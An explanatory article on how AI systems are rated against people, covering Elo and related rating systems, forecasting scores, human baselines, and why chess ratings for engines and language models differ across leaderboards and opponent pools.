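# Rating AI systems against people: how the comparison group changes the result

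## How AI systems are rated against people

Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by comparing it with people, using a chess rating, a rank among human forecasters, or a score above or below that of experts on the same test. The result depends on the comparison group as well as the system. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained at Google DeepMind to play chess. On the chess website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

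### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, began work on his rating system for the United States Chess Federation in 1959, and the world federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes a scale on which the difference between two ratings converts into an expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In the form now common, a player's expected score E in one game is

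E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

where the two R's are the ratings. Between equals the exponent is 0, ten to the power 0 is 1, and E comes to 0.5. A player who is 200 points stronger has an exponent of −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. At 400 points the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the weaker player. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

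An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.76 may win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or win 52 and draw the other 48.

Elo based his table on a normal curve, whereas the formula above uses a logistic one. The choice hardly matters for ordinary gaps. At 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.92 in the table and 0.91 by the formula. The choice matters more when players are very unequal. At 700 points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.01 in the table and nearly 0.02 by the formula. Gaps that large do occur between people and machines. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, puts chess programs about 800 points above the best human players.

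The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. Adding 1000 points to every rating therefore changes no prediction, since (R_opponent + 1000) − (R_player + 1000) = R_opponent − R_player. A player rated 1950 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1750, and so does a player rated 2950 against one rated 2750. Elo kept 2000 as the reference point for a strong club player because chess players already knew it, and remarked that "other numbers could have been used."

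A rating therefore has meaning only inside a pool, the set of players whose results against one another determine their ratings. If two pools never meet, adding 300 points to every rating in one of them would not change the predicted result of any game. Putting a pool's ratings on an outside scale requires an anchor, a player whose rating stays fixed. Comparing ratings across pools without one can produce large errors. By the formula, a player rated 2895 should score 97 percent against a player rated 2299, yet both ratings belong to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues suspect, among other causes, that people and programs on Lichess play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable.

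### Updating ratings and fitting them

Elo's rule for keeping ratings current compares the score a player made with the score the ratings predicted:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. Elo gives a practical range from 10, the FIDE value for established masters in long events, to 32, which the American federation used for its weekend tournaments. With K = 32, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700, so a win raises the player's rating by 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and a loss lowers it by about 8. If both players have the same K, the loser drops by as much as the winner gains, so the pool's average rating would stay the same even if every player improved.

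Ratings computed in this way depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 and each beats the other once, the winner of the first game rises to 1516 and the loser drops to 1484. The first winner is then a slight favourite in the second game, so losing it takes away 17.5 points. That player finishes at 1498.5 and the other at 1501.5. If the same two games were played in the opposite order, the final ratings would be swapped. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the results at once.

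In the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a positive strength β, and player i beats player j with probability β_i / (β_i + β_j). A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as 10^(R/400) gives the Elo formula, so the two systems model a single game the same way and differ only in how they estimate ratings. Bradley-Terry uses maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an Elo update is one step uphill on the same likelihood, taken after a single game, with K as the step size. With a large K, ratings follow real changes in skill quickly but are noisy.

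Suppose A won 30 of 40 games against B, and B won 30 of 40 against C. The best fit makes A three times as strong as B and B three times as strong as C, a difference of 191 points each time. It also predicts that A would win nine in ten games against C, although the two have never met. That prediction depends entirely on the assumption that one number is enough to describe each player's strength.

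Fitting ratings to all the games at once suits players that do not change, such as finished programs. People learn and age, so updating their ratings over time suits them better. Ruoss and colleagues had eleven programs play 400 games per pair, 22,000 in all, and fitted the ratings to all the games together. They then shifted all the ratings by the same amount so that their largest network was rated 2299, its Lichess rating against programs.

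Chatbot leaderboards use the same arithmetic. Each "game" is a pair of answers to one instruction, and a person or another language model picks the better answer. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits ratings to the outcomes and places the models around 1500 on the Elo scale. The fit includes a small penalty on extreme strengths, which also makes 1500 the average of the models on the list. This kind of Elo rating compares a model only with other models, since people may have judged the answers but were not rated themselves.

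Elo's system treats every rating as equally precise, so the rating of a player returning after ten years counts as much as that of someone who plays every weekend. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considers this the system's fundamental weakness. Glickman's Glicko system attaches a ratings deviation (RD) to each rating. A player rated 1850 with an RD of 50 has, with 95 percent confidence, a true strength between 1750 and 1950, which is the rating plus or minus two RDs. The RD also affects how far ratings move after a game. *Glicko-Boost* explains that the rating of a player with a large RD typically changes a lot, while the opponent's tends to change little, because a win over someone of unknown strength is weak evidence. Glicko-2 adds a measure of volatility, which rises when a player's results become erratic.

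Lichess uses a variant of Glicko-2. According to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post on the site's blog, Lichess updates ratings after every game, whereas Glickman's design groups games into periods and rates each group together. The network's "Elo" of 2895 is therefore not strictly an Elo rating, although, as with Elo, adding a constant to every rating would change nothing.

A rating's uncertainty interval accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues report an interval of ±15 points for their chess network's rating in a tournament among programs, but its Lichess rating was 596 points higher against people than against programs.

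### Scoring forecasts

A forecast can be scored without an opponent or another forecast to compare it with. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated test of forecasting by language models, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to an event that happens and 30 percent to one that does not has errors of 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, which average to a Brier score of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question gives 0.25.

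Scoring forecasts by squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening has an expected squared error of 0.16 if they report 80 percent and 0.20 if they report 100 percent.

A forecaster's Brier score doesn't depend on how other forecasters did, but it does depend on how predictable the questions are. On fair coin tosses, nobody can expect a score better than 0.25. On events that happen 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who always answers 95 percent will average under 0.05 without knowing anything about the particular case. A Brier score of 0.10 for an AI system and 0.15 for a group of people is therefore not evidence that the AI system forecasts better unless we know that both answered the same questions at the same time.

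The forecasting website Metaculus deals with easy and hard questions by scoring forecasters against each other. Its peer score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The score is the average difference between that logarithm and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. With three forecasters and an event that happens, the sums look like this:

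| Forecaster | Probability given | Natural logarithm | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.22 | +58 |
| B | 50% | −0.69 | −12 |
| C | 40% | −0.92 | −46 |

A is ahead of B by 0.47 and of C by 0.69, an average of 0.58. The three scores sum to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. (On the site itself the score is also an average over the question's lifetime, with 0 for the time before a forecaster's first entry.)

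If A had still forecast 80 percent but B had forecast 90 percent and C 85 percent, A's peer score would have been −9 instead of +58. A's Brier score would have been 0.04 in both cases. The peer score, like an Elo rating, depends on who else took part. In one respect it depends on them more than Elo does, because Elo's formula gives extra credit for beating a highly rated opponent, while the peer score doesn't adjust for how good the other forecasters were.

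Metaculus chose the measure because it adjusts for question difficulty, so forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. This works as long as the competing forecasters on those questions were about equally good. A bot that scores +10 against beginners has shown much less skill than one that scores +10 against Metaculus's best forecasters.

### Opponents, examinees and users

In a chess match, people are the AI system's opponents. Their moves determine which positions the system has to handle, and the system receives a rating relative to the other players in their pool.

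In most tests of language models, people and the system do the same task separately, and researchers compare their scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a strict version of this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. People would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system, and the system's result would be the percentage of them that it outperforms. That percentage has meaning only in relation to the people sampled. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could reach the 99th percentile of that group in mathematical reasoning and still be worse than most mathematicians, who make up well under one percent of it. A forecasting tournament with peer scores is a mixed case, because people and bots answer the same questions separately but each participant's score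 depends on all the others.

Other researchers measure how a system changes its users' performance. They compare people who have the system with similar people who do not, and the difference in performance is the uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, quotes a definition in which people without the system keep their ordinary tools, such as internet search.

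Results from one of these designs do not reliably predict results from the others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured people alone, an AI alone and people with AI help. Across all its datasets, the AI alone was on average 19 percentage points more accurate than people alone. On a subset of 122 questions where confidence was low, the AI alone got 37.7 percent right and people with the most effective form of help got 38.3 percent, a difference of less than one question. The 19-point gap does not show whether a person working with the AI will do better than the AI alone. The subset scores do not measure uplift, the improvement people get from AI help, because that would require the score of people without help on the same questions.

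### The choices behind a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the task given to the AI system. Many tests have none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that presented one and 305 that did not. Where one exists, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to describe the sample and its recruitment, the spread of human results, any differences between the human and AI tests, and how the testers got people to perform. Even a claim like "above human average" is hard to interpret if the report doesn't define the group of people being compared.

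The most obvious factor is who the people are. Burnell and colleagues would draw on the general adult population. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in running research experiments, the developers hired 24 baseliners (people recruited to do an evaluation's tasks) with research experience directly related to their task. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public and superforecasters, who had earned that label through consistently accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, to forecast the same 200 questions. Choosing researchers by employment history is less strict than choosing superforecasters by their record, because employment history shows experience but not measured success at the task.

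The working conditions of the human participants also differ between studies. *TasteVal* gave its participants between 4 and 16 paid hours to read up on their field before they began, then the same computing and time budgets as the AI systems. They could use the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret the results, and no other AI help was allowed for those tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, gave its participants a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant running on Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8, and it scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks. Because both sides used the same model, that gap is closer to a measure of what a person adds to the model than of what a person can do unaided.

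Testers also have to decide whether people work individually or together, and how to turn several results into one. *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two human attempts at each task. If two people are equally able and differ only by luck, the better of their two attempts falls on average at the 67th percentile of what such people produce, and more attempts raise that percentile further. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt separately with the mean of three runs by the agent. Karger and colleagues use the median forecast of each group, which no single member may have produced.

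The date of a forecast matters too, most visibly because a later forecaster knows more. Karger and colleagues drew up their questions ten days before the deadline to allow time to survey people, and released them to the teams running language models only 24 hours before it. Forecasts from people and models were due on the same day. The superforecasters beat every model in that round, all of them from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

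## How a rating scale is tied to human players

Chess programs play each other far more often than they play people, so their ratings need an anchor before anyone can compare them with human ratings. Leaderboards that rank language models at chess have the same problem and deal with it in different ways. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is rated 1149 on one leaderboard, 1869 on another and 2178 on a third.

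### Setting the level of a list

Suppose three programs have played only each other and have ratings of 1500, 1700 and 1950. The weakest then plays 100 games against people rated 1800 on average and scores 64%. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, so this program belongs at 1900 on the human scale. The testers add 400 points to every rating on the list, which moves the other two programs to 2100 and 2350, although neither has ever played a person.

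Each step in such a chain adds error. If two equal players play a 300-game match with no draws, chance alone can shift the measured difference between them by up to about 40 rating points in either direction (a 95 percent range). An error in the games against people shifts the whole list, and more games among the programs can't reduce it. Errors in later matches affect the players further along the chain. Because independent errors partly cancel, four such matches in a row leave an uncertainty of about 80 points instead of 160.

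Errors in a chain of ratings don't always cancel out. In De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), the engine tester John Kominek describes an experiment in which he varied the limit on how many positions several versions of Stockfish, the strongest widely used chess program, could examine per move. Up to a limit of about 262,000 positions, different versions played each other. Above that, each version played only copies of itself with higher or lower limits. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600, although Kominek has no doubt that the newer versions would win easily at equal limits. The chain even put Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11, but when the two met directly at the highest limit, Stockfish 11 scored 55.6 percent over 648 games.

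According to Kominek, this happened because the newer versions could always draw from some of the test's opening positions. If the weaker side is certain to draw half its games, its score cannot fall below 0.25, and the formula cannot put the stronger side more than 191 points ahead. The newer versions therefore gained fewer points each time the budget doubled. The usual error estimates would not have revealed this because they cover only chance error and rely on the rating formula being right. Kominek proposes having each version play as many others as possible, both stronger and weaker.

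### Differences in slope

A single anchor fixes a list's level but not its slope, which is the number of points on the human scale that correspond to one point on the list. In the example with three programs, suppose that 100 points on the list correspond to only 80 points against people. The strongest program is 450 points above the anchor on the list, so it would be 360 points above it on the human scale, and its correct rating would be 2260 instead of 2350. The error grows with distance from the anchor, so if the anchor is a weak program, the error is largest for the strongest programs.

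Computer Chess Index (2026) gives a direct comparison, because it runs the same bots in controlled engine matches and on Lichess. It finds that the two scales roughly follow the line

Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

so that 100 points on the index correspond to about 55 on Lichess. Five of the bots had these blitz ratings in May 2026:

| Bot | Index | Lichess | Lichess rating predicted by the line |
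|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 446 | 987 |
| Laura 1.1.0 | 1423 | 1679 | 1768 |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2521 | 2350 |
| Anodos 1.3.0 | 2547 | 2311 | 2385 |
| Stockfish 18 (strongest setting) | 3582 | 2981 | 2952 |

The line fits Laura and Stockfish fairly well but is 541 points too high for the random mover. It also can't be right for both Sykora and Anodos, because Anodos is slightly ahead on the index but 210 points behind on Lichess, and a change of level or slope never reverses the order of two players. Computer Chess Index advises caution and has not yet used the line to recalibrate its ratings.

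Rating scales based on different pools of people can also differ in how many points separate the same two skill levels. ChessBenchLLM, which ranks language models on the Lichess scale, uses survey data to estimate equivalent FIDE ratings. A Lichess rating of 1740 becomes about 1468 at FIDE and 2243 becomes about 2132, so a gap of 503 points on Lichess becomes about 664 at FIDE.

Ratings also depend on playing speed. De Billoëz had started the forum thread because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 in blitz but 3600 in the slower rapid games, and concluded that at least one of the two rating lists must be wrong. Kominek replied that no games connected the lists, so the 200-point difference had no meaning. He added that engines make fewer mistakes when they have more time, which brings their ratings closer together.

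### The Swedish engine list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF, began rating chess programs in 1984. Its members ran the games on their own computers at home, at the tournament speed of 40 moves in two hours. By early 1995 they had recorded 41,088 games between 136 computers. To set the overall level of the ratings, the association had also played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, according to its 1995 FAQ.

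The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tied its rating scale to Swedish players. It believed that a chess computer's rating was close to what the computer would earn by playing enough Swedes, but estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength. It also pointed out that its list "only accurately represents the outcome for machines playing against each other."

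SSDF published a margin of error with each rating. For example, Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium had a rating of 2440, with a 95 percent range from 2391 to 2494. That range covers chance in the program's own games but not any error in the games against people. By 1995 SSDF was already finding it difficult to arrange meaningful human opposition for the better programs. Results from the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands gave it some reassurance, because they were fairly consistent with the list.

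The SSDF had to lower the ratings on its list repeatedly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records cuts of 49 and 23 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. In 2000 the association took off another 100 points because the top ratings were too high compared with people's. The cuts add up to about 280 points, and the page records no increases. If too few human games had been the only problem, some corrections should have been increases. A more likely explanation is that programs gained more against older programs than against people.

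If so, the slope was wrong, and lowering every rating by the same amount could not fully fix it. A 100-point cut that corrects the best programs' ratings will make the weaker programs' ratings too low. SSDF had noticed in 1995 that the gap between the top and bottom of its list shrank as members played more games. It suspected a flaw in Elo's system but did not know the cause.

### An engine rating of 3600

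In May 2023 Lc0, which chooses its moves with the help of a neural network, became the first program on the Swedish chess engine list to pass 3600. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Lc0 a rating of 3610 after 297 games and Rebel 16.2 a rating of 3544. By the rating formula, Lc0 should score about 59 percent against Rebel, and the list supports this kind of prediction well.

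A comparison with a grandmaster's FIDE rating of 2800 is much less secure. The formula predicts that the grandmaster would score about one point in a hundred games against an engine rated 3600, but no series of games has tested this. The last correction based on games against people on the wiki's list dates from 2000, so the link to human ratings depends on more than twenty years of games between programs. SSDF regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as uninformative. Genius 3.0 would have stood at about 2340 after the cut of 2000, and linking it to Lc0 in steps of 400 points or less takes at least four matches. If rating gaps between engines overstate the gaps that games against people would show, the error could have accumulated since 2000.

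The engines are still far stronger than any person. PC programs became competitive with elite grandmasters around 2000, according to Kominek, and the top of the list has risen by many hundreds of points since. Even if each of those points were worth only half a point against people, the best engines would be well ahead of the best human players, though the rating of 3600 doesn't measure how far ahead.

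### Closed pools and chosen opponents

People's ratings can lose their connection to the wider scale too. Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in a Virginia prison, played many rated chess games against other inmates. By 1996 his United States Chess Federation rating was above 2700, among the highest in the country. When players have equal K-factors, games within a fixed group cannot raise its average rating, but new inmates kept joining the federation and bringing in rating points, many of which passed to Bloodgood. Whether he manipulated the system on purpose is disputed. There were hardly any games against outsiders to correct his rating.

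Playing outsiders does not solve the problem if a player can choose them. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the highest-rated players in the world, entered several small American tournaments to reach the 40 games needed to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Many of his opponents were rated hundreds of points lower. FIDE's rules treated any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so his expected score never exceeded 0.92. With a K of 10, each win raised his rating by at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent.

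FIDE's rating rules count a gap of more than 400 points as 400. Under this limit, a player who beat ten opponents rated 700 points lower gained 8 points. Without it, the player would have gained 1 point, or 0.1 per win, because Elo's table gives an expected score of 0.99 at that gap. From October 2025 FIDE stopped applying the limit to players rated 2650 or higher.

According to Kominek, stronger players do worse against much weaker ones than their ratings predict, perhaps because people sometimes settle for a quick draw. Using the full rating difference would therefore penalise strong players for entering open tournaments. Limiting the difference corrects for this on average, but a player who reliably beats weak opponents can gain rating points from it.

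Programmers could also raise a chess engine's rating without making it generally stronger, by preparing its opening moves against its main commercial rivals. To counter this, SSDF tested new programs against old ones too, because a programmer was unlikely to own all the old programs that SSDF's members had.

### Language models in a pool of their own

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games of chess. They also added a program that picks a legal move at random and Maia-1100, an engine built to imitate people rated about 1100 on Lichess. Maia-1100 finished first with a rating of 2220.

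The engine's rating on Lichess is about 1600. That is already well above 1100, probably because an engine that plays the move 1100-rated players choose most often avoids many of their rarer mistakes. The further 600 points in its ChessArena rating come from the pool of players there. ChessArena has no anchor and starts every player at 1500, so a rating near 1500 means little more than being average among the participants, who were weak. The random mover ended up at 1524, ahead of seven of the 25 other entries in the main ranking. Liu and colleagues attribute most losses against it to models that forfeited because they failed to produce a legal move.

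Maia-1100's rating of 2220 therefore puts it about 700 points above random play in this pool. The engine's Lichess rating falls outside the 95 percent interval, 2058 to 2382, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in results within the pool. Chessdom reports that Kaggle's Game Arena also ranked language models by games against each other, with more than 40 matches per pairing. More games make such a ranking more precise but don't connect it to human players.

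None of the models in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100, but that result is out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview won six games against the stronger Maia-1900 on 5 March 2026 alone, according to ChessBenchLLM's game records.

### Anchoring language models to people

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tied their ratings to the website Chess.com through Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They treated Dragon's lowest skill level as a Chess.com rating of 250 and added 125 points for each further level. A model plays Dragon at one or more levels, and its rating is the one that best fits all the results, plus 35 points because the models always play Black. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, was rated 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player and −122 for a player that moves at random.

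The accuracy of these ratings depends on the values assigned to Dragon's levels. Against level 5, rated 750, o3 scored 71.9 percent. That result alone would imply a rating of about 950. The overall fit gave 758, so o3 must have done worse against the weakest levels than a player rated 758 should. Technical failures are one possible cause. Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts against Dragon as losses, which lower a model's score most against opponents it would otherwise beat.

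For many models, the chain is one step longer. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project's public ranking, the random mover gets its rating from games against Dragon and then plays the models. Those models' ratings depend on the estimate of Dragon's strength, the random mover's results against Dragon, and their own results against the random mover. The notes also warn against comparing Chess.com ratings with FIDE ratings.

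ChessBenchLLM uses four anchors with fixed ratings, spread across the scale. Three have ratings from games on Lichess: Maia-1100 (1628), Maia-1900 (1816) and a stronger engine called Eubos (2357). The fourth is a random mover, which the board's developer set at 400 because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. Using several anchors guards against errors in the scale's slope, but the random mover and Maia-1100 are 1228 points apart, and many of the models fall between them. By the formula, the random mover should score less than one point in a thousand games against Maia-1100, so games between the two could hardly show whether the gap is the right size.

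Some players appear in more than one of these pools:

| Player | ChessArena | Lichess-anchored board | LLM Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 2220 | 1628 (fixed) | – |
| o3 | 1948 | 1334 | 758 (low effort) |
| Random mover | 1524 | 400 (fixed) | −122 |

Subtracting 592 points from every ChessArena rating would put Maia-1100 at 1628 and o3 at 1356, close to their ratings on the Lichess-anchored board. But it would put the random mover at 932, more than 500 points too high. A constant offset between the two scales therefore explains the upper part of the table but not the lower part.

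Forfeits may account for some of the rest. A model that forfeits a fifth of its games cannot average more than 0.8 points per game, so its rating cannot rise more than about 240 points above its opponents', even if those opponents move at random. When many models in a pool forfeit, the rating gap between random play and good play shrinks.

ChessBenchLLM's developer expects language models to do worse against people than their ChessBenchLLM ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. If so, even a well-anchored rating overestimates how well a model will do against people.

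### One model with three ratings

The 2178 rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes from ChessBenchLLM as of November 2026. It applies to the model at high reasoning effort and is based on only 18 games, with a 95 percent interval of 1973 to 2384. At medium effort, the model was rated 2037 after 60 games.

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported the rating of 1869 in April. It was the highest among the 265 models on a list called AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning). A different model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, led a companion list labelled "Continuation" with a rating of 1810. Doroshenko mentions neither an anchor nor an effort setting.

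*ChessBench* (2026), a short paper written by Anthropic's Claude about the leaderboard of that name, reports the rating of 1149, which was again the highest on the list. The paper describes this as novice strength but says the leaderboard's scale may not match FIDE's. Without a known anchor, the rating cannot support that description, just as a rating of 2220 in ChessArena did not mean that Maia-1100 played at master level.

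If the boards differed only in level and slope, they would at least put the models in the same order. The five highest-rated models in the ChessBench paper also appear on the Lichess-anchored board:

| Model | ChessBench | Lichess-anchored board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1149 | 2178 (high effort), 2037 (medium) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 378 to 523, depending on effort |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 (medium) |
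| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 (high) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 (medium) |

GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on one board and more than 1500 behind on the other. It is ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on the first and far behind it on the second. The intervals for GPT-5.5 on the Lichess-anchored board extend less than 150 points either way, so chance does not plausibly explain the disagreement between the boards. The boards must also differ in how they have the models play, or in which models their opponents suit.

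Reasoning effort alone can make a difference of this size. On the Lichess-anchored board, which uses the same anchors for every model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort. More effort doesn't always help, since GPT-5.5 had a rating of 523 at low effort and 378 at high effort. A model's rating could be off by more than a thousand points if it is listed without the effort setting.

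A model's rating also depends on what the prompt contains. By default, Kolasani and colleagues let a model request the board or a list of legal moves before choosing its move. In this setup, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3 percent against the random mover. When they put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, it scored 96.7 percent. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 410 points, though each score comes from only 30 games. In ChessArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with a list of legal moves and 1616 without one. The prompt for the Lichess-anchored leaderboard includes the position in two formats, along with the moves so far and the model's earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves.

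Rules for illegal moves also vary. The Lichess-anchored leaderboard allows one retry before declaring the game lost, while Kolasani and colleagues allowed three attempts. A strict rule partly tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of the legal moves in chess puzzles, and one model still gave illegal answers 9 percent of the time. They suggest bad formatting as a possible cause.

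Forfeits probably have a modest effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating. The ChessBench paper reports a "coherence" of 0.81 for the model, which is the share of its moves that were legal multiplied by the share of its games without an illegal move. At most 19 percent of its games therefore contained an illegal move. If it forfeited all of those games, its score against equal opponents would fall from 50 to 40.5 percent, a loss of 67 rating points. The loss would be 210 points against opponents it would otherwise have beaten nine times in ten. Both losses are much smaller than the 1029-point gap between the two boards' ratings for the model.

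## Why the same player is strong against some opponents and weak against others

Elo's formula gives each player one number and uses it against every opponent. It therefore assumes that a player does equally well against any two opponents with the same rating. Suppose instead that a system scores 90 percent against opponents of type X and 30 percent against opponents of type Y, all of them rated 2000. An average score of s against them gives the system a rating of

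2000 + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

so the rating depends on how often the system meets each type:

| Opponents | Average score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only type X | 90% | 2382 |
| 80% type X, 20% type Y | 78% | 2220 |
| Half of each | 60% | 2070 |
| Only type Y | 30% | 1853 |

Each rating is correct for its own mix of opponents but can give wrong predictions for a different mix. A rating of 2070 predicts a score of 60 percent against both types, which is 30 percentage points too low for X and 30 too high for Y.

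A system may beat players of type X but lose to players of type Y. If X players also tend to beat Y players, no single ranking fits the results. This is called intransitivity, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple example.

Elo can go wrong even when no players beat each other in a circle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that Elo assumes rating differences add up, which is a stronger condition than a consistent order, and prove that it misjudges some very simple games. For example, suppose A scores 55 percent against both B and C, and B scores 95 percent against C. A has the advantage over both opponents and B has the advantage over C, so the correct order is A, B, C. But if every pair plays equally often, B averages 70 percent and A only 55. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts B about 77 points above A and predicts that B would score 61 percent against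 A, but B actually scores 45. Bertrand and colleagues propose a different rating that recovers the right order in such cases, and it predicted real game results better than Elo did.

### The chess network with two ratings

The Google DeepMind chess network had a far higher Lichess rating against people than against programs. It has 270 million parameters and was trained to predict Stockfish 16's estimates of the winning chances after each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues collected 15.3 billion of these estimates, using positions from ten million Lichess games. During a game, the network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching further ahead.

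The two ratings come from separate sets of blitz games on Lichess. At first the network accepted challenges from both people and bots. People rarely challenge bots, so less than 4.5 percent of its games were against people, and after 228 games its rating was 2299. The researchers then had it refuse challenges from other bots, and after 174 games against people its rating was 2895.

Mixing the two scales would be misleading, as the network and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data show. That version had a Lichess rating of 2713, mostly from games against bots. If this were comparable with the network's 2895, the network would be expected to score 74 percent against Stockfish. But in the researchers' own tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and this version of Stockfish 2711, which corresponds to a score of about 8.5 percent for the network.

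Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the 596-point gap, which they did not investigate further because it wasn't central to their paper.

The first reason is that people resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network is bad at finishing games that it has almost won. Its only input is the current position, with no record of any earlier plan, so when several moves all give a near-certain win, it can switch between them without making progress. It also can't plan ahead to avoid a draw by repetition. The researchers had already reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a winning chance above 99 percent.

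Resignations alone can hardly explain the whole gap. A fall in expected score from 97 to 50 percent is a loss of 47 points in a hundred games, so the network would have to turn 94 of 97 wins into draws, or 47 of them into losses. A direct test would have the network play on against a strong bot from the positions in which people resigned.

The second explanation is that the two pools' ratings have drifted apart, so that 2300 among bots means about the same as 2900 among people. Having several other bots play only people for a while and then only bots would test this. If each bot were rated about 600 points higher against people, the network would have no special weakness, and a constant correction would fix the comparison. If the difference varied widely between bots, no constant would fix it. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network against people, so their results don't include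 this comparison.

The third explanation is that bots punish the network's tactical mistakes, while people often miss them. Chess players of National Master level and above reviewed its games and described its style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices. In one game against a person, the network sacrificed a piece for an attack that was unsound by Stockfish's evaluation. The opponent didn't find the precise moves needed for an advantage and blundered six moves later. Against bots, most of the network's losses resulted from a single tactical blunder that the opponent refuted.

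This is the best direct evidence for any of the three, though it rests on the reviewers' impressions. A more convincing test would use an engine to find the network's serious mistakes in both sets of games and count how often the opponent took advantage of them. If the network made mistakes equally often against people and bots, but bots took advantage of far more of them, its strength would really depend on the type of opponent.

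### Who challenges a bot

Lichess doesn't pair bots with people through its ordinary matchmaking, so a person has to open a list of online bots and challenge one. Some online critics of the paper doubted that these volunteers play like other people with the same ratings, and so doubted that the network was as strong as a grandmaster. One of the researchers replied that the network had played people of every level, beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games. That persuaded at least one critic. The researcher added that many accounts rated around 1500 belonged to much stronger players in disguise.

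Challengers distort a bot's rating when they play above or below their own ratings. Weak challengers who play at their rated level don't inflate it, because the formula takes their ratings into account. People who challenge a bot for fun, perhaps because losing to a machine is less upsetting, may play carelessly, which would make the bot's rating too high. Strong players with low-rated accounts would make it too low.

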